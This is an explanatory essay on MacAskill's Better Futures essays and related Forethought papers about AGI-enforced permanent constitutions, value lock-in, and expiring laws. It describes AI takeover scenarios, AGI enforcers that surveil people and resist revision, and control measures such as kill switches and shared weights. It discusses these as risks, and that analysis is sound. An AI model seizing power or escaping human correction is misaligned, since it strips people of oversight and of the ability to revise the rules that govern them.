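# Forethought's Better Futures essays on permanent and revisable AI-enforced rules

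## What are the Better Futures essays, and why do they bear on AI-enforced rules?

William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) is a series of six essays on ways to improve the long-run future other than preventing human extinction. Its publisher, Forethought, is a research nonprofit in Oxford that studies how the world might get through the arrival of superintelligent AI. Private donors fund Forethought, according to its *About us* page. MacAskill is a senior research fellow there and was previously an associate professor of moral philosophy at the University of Oxford. He also co-founded several organisations (listed on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page) in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

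The series covers topics from population ethics to the ownership of star systems. It bears on AI-enforced rules because MacAskill argues in the fourth essay that once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, a government could build AI systems that understand, obey and enforce a constitution, which could then stay in force indefinitely. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Until now every law has depended on people to carry it out, and people die and change their minds. In the fifth essay he recommends, partly in response, that major new laws and institutions should end on a set date unless someone renews them. He doesn't combine these ideas into a general account of which rules should be permanent and which open to amendment, so a reader has to assemble his answer from several essays and related work.

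### The six essays

All six carry the date 3 August 2025.

1. *Introducing Better Futures*: MacAskill sets out the case for treating the quality of the future as a problem comparable in importance to survival.
2. *No Easy Eutopia*: Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a near-best future is a narrow target, which a society could miss by a long way while looking like a utopia to people today.
3. *Convergence and Compromise*: Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would find their way to that target anyway, and they put more hope in bargains between different moral views than in everyone coming to agree.
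4. *Persistent Path-Dependence*: MacAskill argues that events within present lifetimes could shape the future for about as long as civilisation lasts.
5. *How to Make the Future Better*: MacAskill lists things that people could do now, from delaying the settlement of space to working out what rights AI systems should have.
6. *Supplement: The Basic Case for Better Futures*: MacAskill and Philip Trammell give the argument of the first essay in mathematical form.

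MacAskill offers the practical proposals very tentatively. He writes in the fifth essay that he has not vetted them deeply and expects many "will turn out to be misguided or even net-negative" on further investigation. One of them, the advice to put expiry dates on new laws, takes up only four short paragraphs. He calls the whole perspective "still embryonic". He also has doubts about the method. Most of the series follows abstract arguments wherever they lead, and a footnote to the first essay grants that readers might worry about being led astray by them, a worry he shares. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a review on the effective altruism movement's forum, finds the central argument "surprisingly robust" but the series too speculative about how the future will go.

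### Surviving and Flourishing

The case for the series starts from a split between two quantities. *Surviving* (S) is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or, for instance, through a takeover by AI systems with worthless goals. *Flourishing* (F) is how good the future should be, on average, if humanity does avoid that. The unit is the "best feasible future", which MacAskill defines as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go. To a first approximation, MacAskill and Trammell reason, the expected value of the future is the product of the two:

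expected value ≈ S × F

MacAskill's example sets S at 80% and F at 10%, which he says is close to his own view. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Keeping survival at 80% but making every surviving future as good as it could be would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

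The multiple depends heavily on the inputs. Solving survival completely gains (1 − S) × F, and solving quality completely gains S × (1 − F). With S at 95% and F at 5%, the second gain is 361 times the first, and with S at 99% and F at 1%, it is 9,801 times. Quality is the larger problem whenever S is greater than F. So MacAskill replied to a critic, in the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, that if Flourishing is 10% or less, his argument only needs the risk of catastrophe this century to be below 90%. He added that the argument gets much weaker as that risk goes up.

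The 10% figure is a judgement, and MacAskill's estimate has changed over time. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that the arguments in their essay raised his estimate to close to 10%, and that further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

The size of a problem is only part of the case for working on it. MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving, and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, so the two roughly cancel. Taken literally, these guesses would leave Flourishing with its full advantage in scale, which they put at around a hundredfold. Yet they conclude only that the two causes are "at least in the same ballpark", which suggests that they don't rely heavily on these numbers. They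 write that if the case for Flourishing fails, it probably fails on tractability.

### The wash-out objection

One version of the tractability worry is that the effects of what people do now may fade over long enough stretches of time, which would defeat the whole project. MacAskill says the effects of an action "wash out" by some time if the action makes no predictable difference, or a negligible one, to the value of anything after that time. Sceptics often make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent. If they are right on both counts, the 72 points would still be available in principle, but nobody could knowingly do anything to gain them, so anyone who cares about the very long run should work only on survival.

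MacAskill begins his reply by questioning the exception. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. On these estimates, preventing extinction mostly affects who occupies our corner of the universe, and only partly whether anyone does. If the replacements would be about as good as humanity's descendants, preventing extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears.

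AI takeover is a stronger example. AI systems that displaced humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own, so anyone who calls takeover a long-term disaster is predicting that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. Many people who accept the wash-out objection make that prediction. MacAskill sees no good reason to allow this prediction but rule out predictions about whether American or Chinese dominance this century would lead to a better long-run future.

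This catches the sceptic who worries about AI takeover. It does nothing against one who is willing to give up that worry as well, and so MacAskill also needs actual examples of effects that last. He sets three conditions for them:

- The effect could easily have failed to happen, had history gone another way.
- It should be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, assuming that lifespan is long.
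- It should change what we expect the future to be worth, even in the very distant future.

He calls an effect that meets all three conditions *persistent path-dependence*. The conditions match the three factors that *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) uses to weigh long-term effects: how much value a feature of the world adds per unit of time, how long the feature lasts, and how far it depended on a particular choice.

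AGI-enforced institutions are the first example on MacAskill's list. They easily meet the first condition, because different drafters would have written a different constitution. Whether the text was good or bad would affect the value of everything done under it. Ordinary constitutions lack the required persistence, which AGI might provide.

### From "value lock-in" to path-dependence

MacAskill had been worrying about this for some years, and in *What We Owe the Future* he called the danger "value lock-in". He argued that AGI software can be copied accurately and run indefinitely, so a ruling ideology could in principle last as long as civilisation does. He wanted humanity to keep its options open and to reflect for a long time, centuries if necessary, before doing anything irreversible. He also acknowledged a "lock-in paradox", in which some institutions may have to be locked in to prevent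 a worse lock-in.

In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of the book, the economist Robin Hanson complained that the label "value lock-in" covered two different processes. In the first, a single power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the second, nobody takes over, but competition between many groups gradually makes the "fittest" values the most common. AI-enforced rules fall mostly under the first process.

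By 2025 MacAskill had grown wary of the word "lock-in" because of how people define it. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) used it for the ways humanity could lose its potential, including an unrecoverable dystopia. On Ord's definition, lock-in happens when key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change", which is close to the everyday sense of the word.

MacAskill thinks the best definition of lock-in is the one in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2023). A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out, but much less uncertainty afterwards, with far fewer outcomes having a non-trivial probability. The definition does not require the other outcomes to be impossible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most concerned about *global value lock-in*,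 where all powerful actors end up with values from a much narrower range than before and are very unlikely ever to leave it.

They avoid Ord's wording because it requires deciding who has the power to make a change, which can be hard. For example, a ruler might design a generation of AI officials to dislike a certain reform. It is unclear whether those officials could adopt it, since nothing stops them except that they will never want to. MacAskill has similar cases in mind when he says that emphasizing inescapable states leaves out some of the central scenarios, in which the people in charge could change course but don't.

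Defining lock-in as the persistence of a state of society also has problems. The definition depends on what counts as the same state. A standard that is too loose would include a pleasant society that happens to last a few thousand years, while one that is too strict would exclude a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. The definition also misses events that change the long-run future without creating a lasting state. For example, if one country came to dominate the world after superintelligence arrived, its system of government might later change beyond recognition, but the long-run future could still be very different from what it would have been if another country had dominated.

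Finnveden and colleagues' definition handles all of this, but MacAskill points out that it is vague, because it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". Under this definition, lock-in is a large amount of predictable path-dependence, so he prefers to talk about path-dependence directly. While drafting, he also found that the term "lock-in" confused readers and risked making them underestimate how much they could affect the future's course. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which matters a good deal for rules. Their definition treats a rash decision to freeze someone's current best guess in the same way as the settled view of a society that has reflected at length and would still listen to a new argument.

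### Three kinds of rule

None of the essays sorts rules by how they can end, but an invented example can illustrate the distinction. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman include a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction among the goals that an AGI-based institution could preserve. Suppose a group of countries bans weapons made from engineered pathogens and has AI inspectors enforce the ban.

The ban might be *permanent*. The treaty contains no way to change it, and the inspectors treat any attempt as a violation, even when every member country supports the change. If the drafters defined "pathogen" badly, or a vaccine programme later needs small amounts of a forbidden agent, the members have no lawful remedy.

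The ban might instead be *amendable*. Two thirds of the members can vote to redraw the definition or repeal the ban, and the inspectors enforce whatever text the last valid vote produced. The voting procedure still has to stay fixed, since the inspectors must be able to tell a real vote from a forged one. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a similar design, an institution that can be changed only through a few approved processes, such as a democratic vote or further moral reflection. The paper says such an institution is plausibly a good thing, and that it might need some of the same mechanisms as locking in particular values.

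Or the ban might be *expiring*, meaning that it lapses after 20 years unless the members vote to renew it. Lawyers call this a reauthorization clause, and MacAskill recommends it for major new laws and institutions. If nobody acts, an expiring ban ends, whereas an amendable ban stays in force. That shifts power between the members. If repeal takes two thirds of the votes, a little over a third of the members can keep an amendable ban, but if renewal takes two thirds, the same minority can end an expiring one.

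A rule's legal form does not determine whether it is locked in. The permanent ban is the obvious candidate under Ord's definition. Under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, the amendable ban also qualifies if adopting it makes repeal very unlikely from then on, and the expiring ban qualifies if its renewal becomes nearly certain. A treaty declared perpetual might not qualify if its enforcers are weak or open to bribery.

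## How could an AI-enforced constitution last indefinitely, and how likely is that?

In MacAskill's design for a lasting constitution, AI systems enforce the rules instead of people. He starts with the simplest case, a *global hegemon*: a country, company, alliance or world government that holds dominant military power after AGI arrives and wants to make a constitution permanent. The hegemon would take four steps.

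1. *Align an AGI with the constitution.* The hegemon builds a system that understands the text and has enforcing it as its goal. The text can be very complex.
2. *Give it power to enforce.* The AGI might run the country outright. Alternatively, every military and police AI obeys the constitution, prevents violations, and consults the constitutional AGI when the text is unclear. Preventing violations includes watching for anyone who tries to build soldiers or police with other loyalties.
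3. *Store copies.* The hegemon keeps the AGI's neural weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) in many places, so that no single accident can wipe them out.
4. *Reload the original.* The enforcing systems learn on the job, which changes their weights and might change their goals. So the hegemon starts up the stored original and has it check them.

MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's short summary of the essay, he adds that the ghosts' views would be decisive. Without an amendment, an old text's meaning usually changes because new judges read it differently, and that would no longer be possible.

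A country that isn't a hegemon could take the same steps within its own borders, and its constitution could last indefinitely if the country later came to dominate the world or kept a stable share of power. Two countries could also do this by treaty. Each would need proof that all of the other's military and police AIs were built to obey the treaty, since one hidden robot army could undo it. MacAskill thinks that better interpretability, which means working out what a network's weights mean, could in principle provide that proof. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that a third-party "treaty bot" could enforce the treaty instead. They point out that such a treaty could keep binding both countries after both had come to regret it.

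### The technical argument

MacAskill takes the argument from *AGI and Lock-in*, whose PDF is dated October 2022, a year before the paper's release on the web. Before that paper, the argument had little detailed support. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in most important century*, called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and could cite only informal notes by Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*.

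Preserving the goal is the easiest part. A written text leaves gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. A stored mind could answer such questions, provided that its data stayed intact. Redundant copies would protect the data, because the error rate of a majority vote among them falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. For example, if each copy of a bit had a 1% chance of flipping, a vote among three copies would be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a vote among five about once in 100,000.

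The same method protects a computation. The institution runs each part on several machines and passes on the most common output. With *w* operations and *n* copies of each, the expected number of errors is roughly

w × e^(−cn)

where *c* depends on how reliable the hardware is. To keep this constant as *w* grows, *n* only has to grow in proportion to log(*w*). Going from a million operations to a trillion, for example, roughly doubles the number of copies. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and an earthquake can wreck a whole data centre at once. So the institution also spreads its copies around the world and replaces any that it loses.

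Alignment is harder, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved it. But they argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version. Human-level systems would be enough. A dominant institution could ban competing AI, so its own systems could be slow and very expensive to vet. Small errors in their goals would also be acceptable. For example, an AI inspector enforcing a ban on pathogen weapons could occasionally misjudge a vaccine laboratory, as long as it stopped every flagrant violation. If people never solve even this version but keep building stronger AI, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, so ordinary human politics probably wouldn't continue then either.

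Then there is value drift. Error correction protects data from damage, but it doesn't stop a working mind from changing its views as it learns. The paper offers several defences:

- For a novel or high-stakes decision, the institution starts up a clean copy of the original and tells it only what it needs to know.
- Systems that do routine work go back to a well-tested state at frequent intervals.
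- Many copies with slightly different backgrounds judge the same question, and the majority view wins.
- Less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones and test their loyalty in simulated crises.

Voting removes random drift, but it doesn't help if the same discovery pushes every copy in the same direction. A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok*, a 2026 post by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argued that this could happen even to an AGI with "fixed" values, because new evidence can change the meaning of the concepts in which its goals are expressed. If biologists learned to build organisms unlike anything in nature, a ban on "pathogens" might or might not cover them. The reloaded original would have to learn the new biology before it could answer, and the answer might depend on who taught it. Finnveden and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest briefing several copies in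 different ways and having them discuss the case. An institution that still feared drift could keep its systems away from troublesome arguments or, as the surest protection, halt philosophy and even technological progress altogether.

To guard against enemies, an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could build far more loyal AGIs than there are people and, at the extreme, assign one to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting roughly a human brain's worth of computing power cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expected the price to fall. They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary, since it might be enough to stop others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Their main uncertainty here is cybersecurity, because a centralised world might be vulnerable to a single worldwide hack.

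They call the arguments about storage and dominance solid, and are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society could more likely than not be stable for a trillion years, and they consider their estimate of at least 20% fairly robust. All these estimates are about what a determined and well-funded group could do.

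### Other ways to make power or values last

AGI-enforced institutions are one of seven mechanisms that MacAskill discusses. Three of the others don't need a constitution. Rulers could become immortal, through medicine or by uploading their minds. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People could also design their successors to share their values. A dictator might then not need surveillance, because the population would sincerely approve of the regime. Finally, people could modify themselves. A zealot, for example, might make their faith immune to evidence.

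The rest work by removing sources of disruption. At technological maturity, when society has discovered nearly everything it ever will, new inventions no longer upset the balance of power. If power is concentrated globally, there are no strong foreign competitors. And where defence is much easier than attack, rivals can each keep what they hold. MacAskill thinks star systems are more likely than not to be this easy to defend. An attacker would have to cross light-years in plain view, and a cloud of dust could destroy ships arriving near the speed of light. He notes that frozen borders alone wouldn't amount to lock-in, because ideas could still spread across them.

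Competition is a serious threat to any one country's constitution. A reader of MacAskill's summary asked what would happen if several undying institutions with conflicting values fought each other, and suggested that natural selection would take over. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi studies this kind of outcome, in which competition produces a world almost no one would have chosen. Assadi finds three conditions that could each in principle prevent it: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong defensive advantage. These closely match MacAskill's hegemon, treaty and well-defended star systems. A country with none of them could follow all four steps perfectly and still lose its constitution in a war.

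### Lock-in escape velocity

Leaders could build the enforcement system in stages. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make a further 20 years very likely, then a further 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*, by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine adds years to life expectancy faster than they age.

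The table uses invented figures. In both cases the regime has a 10% risk of losing power in the first period.

| Periods | Chance of still holding power if the risk stays at 10% | Chance if the risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 35% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 81% |

The regime is certain to fall eventually if its risk of falling stays constant, but it has about an 81% chance of never falling if that risk halves each period.

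MacAskill gives the general condition in a footnote. Let *h(t)* be the hazard rate, meaning the risk per unit of time that the regime ends at time *t*, given that it has lasted until then. The chance that it survives beyond *t* is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

This stays above zero forever only if the total hazard over all time is finite, which requires *h* to fall faster than 1/*t*.

His own example might not meet this condition. Suppose the leaders face a 10% risk of losing power in every term, and each term is twice as long as the one before, starting at 10 years. Their risk per year keeps falling, but only about as fast as 1/*t*, so they are still certain to lose power eventually. Even without reaching escape velocity, though, they could outlast every state in history. They would have a 35% chance of completing ten terms, which add up to 10,230 years, and a 12% chance of completing twenty,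 which add up to more than 10 million years.

A group could also entrench its rules gradually, first securing its own position and only later fixing particular laws. In his October 2025 post *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill adds that this could happen even if no one starts with a long-term plan. He thinks the point of no return might come before AGI exists, and that reaching escape velocity may already be possible. One commenter observed that this account assumes the leaders' motivation stays the same. If later leaders want something else, the power they inherit won't preserve the original rules.

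### MacAskill's estimate and the date of AGI

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance here measures how widely the possible futures are spread in value, weighted by their probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the future will be either excellent or worthless, with even odds. If the variance fell by a third, the odds would typically have shifted to about 79 to 21, one way or the other, by 2100. That is a large change, but it leaves much undecided. The figure covers all of his mechanisms together, and it is not a one-in-three chance of lock-in. He gives no separate probability for an AGI-enforced constitution.

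His first reason is timing. In 2025 he cited Metaculus forecasts that gave AGI, on one definition, a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. On a related question, the site's median date in February 2025 was mid-2030.

In the short summary published by Forethought, MacAskill gave a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI, would start within ten years. His claim about this century doesn't depend on it starting that soon. If AGI didn't arrive until 2045, people would still have 55 years left this century to build an AGI-enforced institution. An earlier date would leave people less time to prepare.

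He also expects AGI to concentrate power, because a small lead could quickly become decisive during an intelligence explosion. The upheaval would give leaders a reason to secure their position at least temporarily, and longer lifespans would give them more to gain by keeping it. Finnveden and colleagues add that a very rich society could easily spare the resources to stay stable. They also think rivals might want an AGI enforcer so that they could trust each other's promises.

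### Would anyone choose it, and would it hold?

*AGI and Lock-in* mainly makes claims about what is feasible, and it allows that almost no one might want an ultra-stable institution whose goal even its founders could never change. As evidence that people would try, MacAskill cites the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched against the Cathars, which killed about 200,000 people, and Stalin's Great Terror, which killed around a million. These cases show that rulers will go to great lengths to suppress opposition, but they are weaker evidence that rulers would bind themselves. A dictator who followed the four steps would be giving final authority to a machine loyal to a text, and might well prefer an army of loyal AIs with no constitution. The design seems more attractive to rivals who don't trust each other, or to founders who fear their successors.

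MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot, so past instability need not mean that nothing will last. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will probably enter one eventually. They trace past instability to foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology and internal rebellion, and argue that AGI could remove each of these. The evidence on death is mixed. They cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but also an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. An immortal ruler would still need protection from coups and invasions.

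If every institution that reflected for long enough reached the same moral conclusions, the choice of founding text would matter much less. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this might happen, in which case their claim would hold only for institutions that refuse to do some kinds of philosophy. One argument for such convergence is that very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves, so even those with a weak desire to do good might spend most of their resources on it. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi answer that people might spend the money on endless temples to a favoured god. A dictator could also discover what is right and not care, or avoid the arguments altogether. Convergence therefore seems likely only among people who already want to do whatever is right and are free to change course. An AGI loyal to a fixed text might lack both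 that desire and that freedom.

Alien civilisations are the only rivals that a dominant institution on Earth couldn't suppress in advance. Finnveden and colleagues consider them the most likely source of disruption to an otherwise stable society, but expect first contact to be billions of years away.

### The January 2026 restatement

*Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Assadi, uses the claim about persistence to argue against *Maxipok*, Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. One defence of the rule is that nothing else has lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that lock-in this century is reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction. The two mechanisms they find most plausible are AGI-enforced institutions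 and the division of star systems. They also allow that AGI systems might set up such institutions without human designers.

The new wording is hard to compare with the 2025 estimate because MacAskill and Assadi don't say how likely extinction is. They also use "lock-in", a word MacAskill had grown wary of, for a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. A third of the variance could disappear without civilisation entering such a state.

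They illustrate the stakes with an imagined choice in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If a surviving future without that government is worth 100, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it 95, yet Maxipok favours accepting it.

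One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, which summarizes the paper, doubted that such mild cases are typical. The commenter thought most lock-ins that predictably lead away from the best outcomes would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise possible. They would then count as existential catastrophes, and preventing them would already be a priority under Maxipok. Another commenter thought the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on a procedure for deciding.

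## Why do the essays want new rules kept open to revision?

MacAskill thinks the drafters of an AI-enforced constitution would almost certainly get something wrong, and their text could last for a million years. His case for keeping new rules open to revision is spread across the series. He argues that near-best futures are a narrow target, that present moral views are probably wrong somewhere, that reflection can correct them, and that a permanent rule would stop the correction.

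In the introduction to the series, MacAskill writes that people should act as though they have "almost no idea" what the best feasible futures would look like. He hopes for much more moral progress and expects people to learn a lot about what is possible, so he thinks committing now to one vision would be a great mistake. He can argue this without identifying which current belief is wrong. If a constitution settles ten independent moral questions, and its drafters have a 90% chance of getting each one right, they have only about a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

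In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill points out that many of the ideal societies described since Plato's *Republic* look dystopian to modern readers, and he expects any utopia designed today to look abhorrent to "our more-enlightened descendants". By calling them more enlightened, he assumes that later people judge better than earlier ones. A sceptic could say they only judge differently, in which case the old utopias are evidence that values change but not that they improve.

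People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. In Forethought's third essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. Those engineers could also change a design after it crashed, whereas the drafters of a permanent rule could not change it if it turned out badly.

### Value as a product of factors

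In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model of why the target is so narrow. They treat the value of a future as the product of several factors, each of which can be anywhere from 0 (worthless) to 1 (as good as possible):

V = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

One factor might be how a society treats digital minds, and another might be how it uses the resources of other star systems. If every factor is at 1 except for one at 0.1, the future is worth 0.1, so a society could do very well in nearly every respect and still lose 90% of the available value. A permanent rule that held one factor at 0.1 would cap the future at that level, however well later generations did on everything else.

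The argument depends heavily on treating the value of the future as a product of factors. If nine factors were at 1 and a badly drafted permanent rule held a tenth at 0.1, the future would be worth 0.1. Averaging the factors would instead give 0.91, and the rule would be only a minor flaw.

The value of keeping a rule open to revision also depends on whether later decisions would be better than the first one. Suppose, for illustration, that the drafters have even odds of choosing correctly, that the rule leaves its factor at 1 if they do and at 0.1 if they don't, and that all the other factors are at 1. Making the rule permanent gives an expected value of 0.55. Leaving it open raises this to 0.91 if a later review would reach the right answer 90% of the time. If the review would be right only half the time, the option to revise adds nothing and the expected value stays at 0.55.

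### Explicitly temporary commitments

MacAskill recommends reauthorization clauses in Forethought's fifth essay. A law's term could be set in calendar time, such as 20 years, or in "subjective" time, with the law ending after a certain amount of computation.

The second clock is appealing because an intelligence explosion could bring a great deal of change in a few years. Suppose the world does one unit of computation this year and doubles the amount every year after. A law written to last for 20 units would come up for renewal in a little over four years, or just over two if computation grew tenfold each year. MacAskill doesn't specify whose computation would count or who would measure it. Those details would matter because anyone with enough chips could bring the renewal vote forward by running them harder.

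He finds temporary commitments most compelling where people "simply don't, currently, have the wisdom to know" what the right decision is. His main examples are the rights of AI systems and the use of space resources, and he says the governance of a national or multilateral AGI project could be another.

The first decisions in these areas could affect almost everything that follows. MacAskill expects nearly all future beings to be digital, so early laws on AI rights could set the precedent for how most minds are treated. Almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. Even within it, the sun emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and a country that seized much of this could outgrow its rivals without fighting them. Whoever runs an AGI project might end up controlling the world.

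A temporary law can have permanent effects. If a 20-year licence let a company send ships to other stars, the ships would keep going after the licence lapsed. This may be why MacAskill also wants to delay some actions. He suggests that any new space treaty could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and thinks an advocate might get such a clause adopted without much pushback. He also considers rules that take effect when a trigger is met, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of the Earth's.

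### Jefferson's 19 years

MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson as a famous proponent of the idea. Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that "no society can make a perpetual constitution, or even a perpetual law", because the earth belongs to the living. He argued that every law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right". He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, after which most adults would have had no say in the law.

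Jefferson cared about consent, so on his view even a flawless law should expire when the generation that made it has gone, whereas MacAskill is worried about mistakes. If people lived much longer, Jefferson's term would lengthen too, but MacAskill would have as much reason as before to want an early review. Madison wasn't persuaded, and the United States never adopted Jefferson's rule, so the letter contains an argument for expiry but no evidence about how it works in practice.

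Jefferson argued in his letter that the power to repeal bad laws isn't enough, because faction, bribery and unfair representation can block a repeal that most people want. If a law expires by default, its supporters have to assemble the votes to renew it.

AI enforcement could add an obstacle to this list. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) observes that human officials detect and punish only some breaches of the law, because their time and attention are limited. AI agents might catch every one. Kolt fears that such "perfect enforcement" would suppress civil disobedience and hinder legal reform, since people who wanted to challenge a law might face penalties before they could put their case to a court. Under the invented ban on pathogen weapons, for example, a vaccine laboratory might want to grow a borderline strain to bring a test case, but perfect inspectors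 would close the laboratory before it could do so.

A reauthorization clause would help here, because the vote takes place whether or not anyone has managed to challenge the rule. But the voters might have less evidence to judge the rule by, since people often learn that a law is bad by watching what happens when someone breaks it.

Kolt also describes the opposite danger, that AI agents could write new rules so quickly that people no longer know what the law is. This is a reason to be careful with the computation clock, because fast enough progress could trigger votes every few weeks, and nobody would have time to think about any of them.

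### Intelsat

MacAskill's one example of a successful temporary commitment is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Each member's votes depended on its estimated use of the system. The United States started with 60.1%, and the agreements guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5% of the votes, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. A private American company, COMSAT, managed the network.

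The interim agreements required the United States to convene talks on permanent terms. The talks opened in February 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share of the vote at 40%, took management away from COMSAT after a transition, and created a procedure for countries to set up separate regional systems.

Both sides had expected something like this. The Europeans had no technology of their own to bargain with in 1964, but everyone thought the American lead would shrink, so the Europeans accepted weak terms in return for a promise to renegotiate. The Americans wanted a quick victory in the space race and control while the members chose the type of satellite. In return, they were willing to accept less influence later, though they tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

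This case shows that a dominant country can accept temporary terms and give up its majority when the time comes. MacAskill also says that the temporary terms helped bring the other countries on board, which fits the history. But this is a single case, chosen because it succeeded, so it can't show how often interim arrangements end as planned rather than quietly becoming permanent.

Intelsat also isn't quite an example of what MacAskill recommends. Its members had a duty to negotiate, but the old terms stayed in force during the four years of talks. The new terms reflected a change in bargaining power, as the members had foreseen, and not moral learning. The case is therefore better evidence that rules can follow shifts in power than that people will use a review to correct their mistakes.

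The biggest doubt about applying the model to AGI is that the leader's advantage might grow. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects to become more dominant. If an intelligence explosion made a small lead decisive, the leading country might have little reason to join the second round of talks.

### Interim terms for an AGI project

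MacAskill has nevertheless drafted a treaty of this kind. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", run by the United States and eight allied countries, with others free to join. The treaty is explicitly interim, and its members must make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner.

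Until then, they can amend the treaty by a two-thirds vote. Votes are proportional to equity, and the United States holds 52%, so no amendment can pass without its support. To stop the United States from seizing the project, the leaders of every founding member have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder also holds part of the encrypted model weights, and two thirds of the founders have to agree before anyone can decrypt the full weights.

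The draft doesn't say what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the old terms continue, as they did at Intelsat, the United States keeps its majority and may be happy to let the talks drag on. If the treaty lapses, that also favors the United States, which is well placed to take over what is left because half of the project's computing power is on its soil.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, gives the reasons for an interim arrangement. They argue that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government, because its board would decide what the AGI obeys and the AGI might give the project overwhelming power. Designing a good world government is very hard, and they expect people to do it much better after more thought and with AGI's help.

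The essays' proposed voting rules illustrate why a later review would be needed. Each country's voting power would be fixed at the outset, because with one vote per person, a country could seize control by rapidly creating digital citizens. But as populations change, the fixed shares could end up wildly out of proportion, so a rule that was sensible for the first ten years could be indefensible after a hundred.

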